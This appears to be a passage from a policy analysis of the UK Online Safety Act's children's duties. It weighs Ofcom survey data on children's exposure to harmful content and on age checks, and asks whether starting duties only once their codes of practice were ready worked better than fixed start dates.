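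Ofcom also tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026. YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children* reprints the main results. About 8 per cent of children tried to reach pornography. Half of those reached only sites with age checks, and 87 per cent of that group's visits lasted less than 30 seconds. The checks probably turned many of these children away. But the 8 per cent is only about 56 children, and the study can't show how much behaviour changed because it started after the duties began.

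Ofcom surveyed children aged 11 to 17 in March and April 2025, before the children's duties began, and again in November and December. Its *Children's Online Experiences* (2026) compares the results for social media.

| What children recalled from the past four weeks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any listed type of harmful content | 70% | 73% |
| The most harmful types, such as pornography or suicide content | 30% | 31% |
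| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Inappropriate content that upset, scared or made them uncomfortable | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats the first two results as unchanged and suggests that the fall in upsetting content may mean children saw less of the worst material. That is possible, but the share who recalled the most harmful types, which platforms are supposed to keep from children altogether, did not fall. Among children who had seen them, the proportion who named TikTok as a source rose from 35 to 42 per cent, while the proportion who named YouTube fell from 32 to 25 per cent.

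The survey relies on children's memories, has no comparison group, and held its second round only four months after the duties began. Publicity about the new rules may also have made children more likely to notice harmful content. Still, a large early improvement should have shown up. Age checks may not have reached enough children to produce one. In a separate survey of 8- to 17-year-olds with social media profiles, the share whom a service had asked to prove their age rose from 41 to 51 per cent between July 2025 and January 2026. Of those asked, the share who met a check stronger than stating their age rose from 25 to 43 per cent. Together, these figures mean that only about 22 per cent of the children had met a stronger check by January, up from about 10 per cent in July.

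In May 2026, STV News reported in *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'* that TikTok and YouTube considered the feeds they show children safe already and had made no significant new commitments on them. In August, Ofcom's head of online safety wrote in *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (Griffiths, 2026) that children still faced "unacceptable levels" of harmful content. By then the government had announced a social media ban for under-16s, less than a year after the children's duties began.

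This makes it hard to estimate how much harm the earlier wait caused. According to Internet Matters' *Rising harms, new rules*, 77 per cent of children aged 9 to 17 had experienced harm online before July 2025, more than a year earlier. But exposure to harm on social media barely changed once the duties applied, so starting them sooner might not have helped those children much. The harm from waiting is clearer for pornography, because many sites introduced age checks only when the law required them.

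### Compared with a fixed date

If Parliament had started both sets of duties on 26 April 2025, 18 months after the Act passed, the illegal content duties would have begun nearly six weeks later than they did. The children's duties would have begun three months earlier, but only two days after companies saw the final code. Tying each set of duties to its code let Ofcom start the first set as soon as the code was ready, and platforms never had to guess what the second set required. Parliament also didn't have to pass an emergency law to move a date, whereas the EU did for high-risk AI.

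The disadvantage of making duties wait for a code is that any delay to the first code also delays protection, with no limit. The Commission's 2025 proposal to tie the EU's AI duties to the availability of compliance support included final dates. In the UK, the timing depended on Ofcom, a single public regulator with a legal deadline, which it met for the main codes. The EU was waiting for private standards bodies. A fixed date would not have solved the problem of narrow codes, because section 49 protects a platform that follows the code, regardless of when the duty begins.

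Parliament could have kept the advantages of tying duties to codes and still limited the wait. If the Act had started each duty with its code, or on 26 October 2025 if the code was not ready by then, the illegal content and children's duties would have begun when they did, and the fraudulent advertising duties would have had a deadline.
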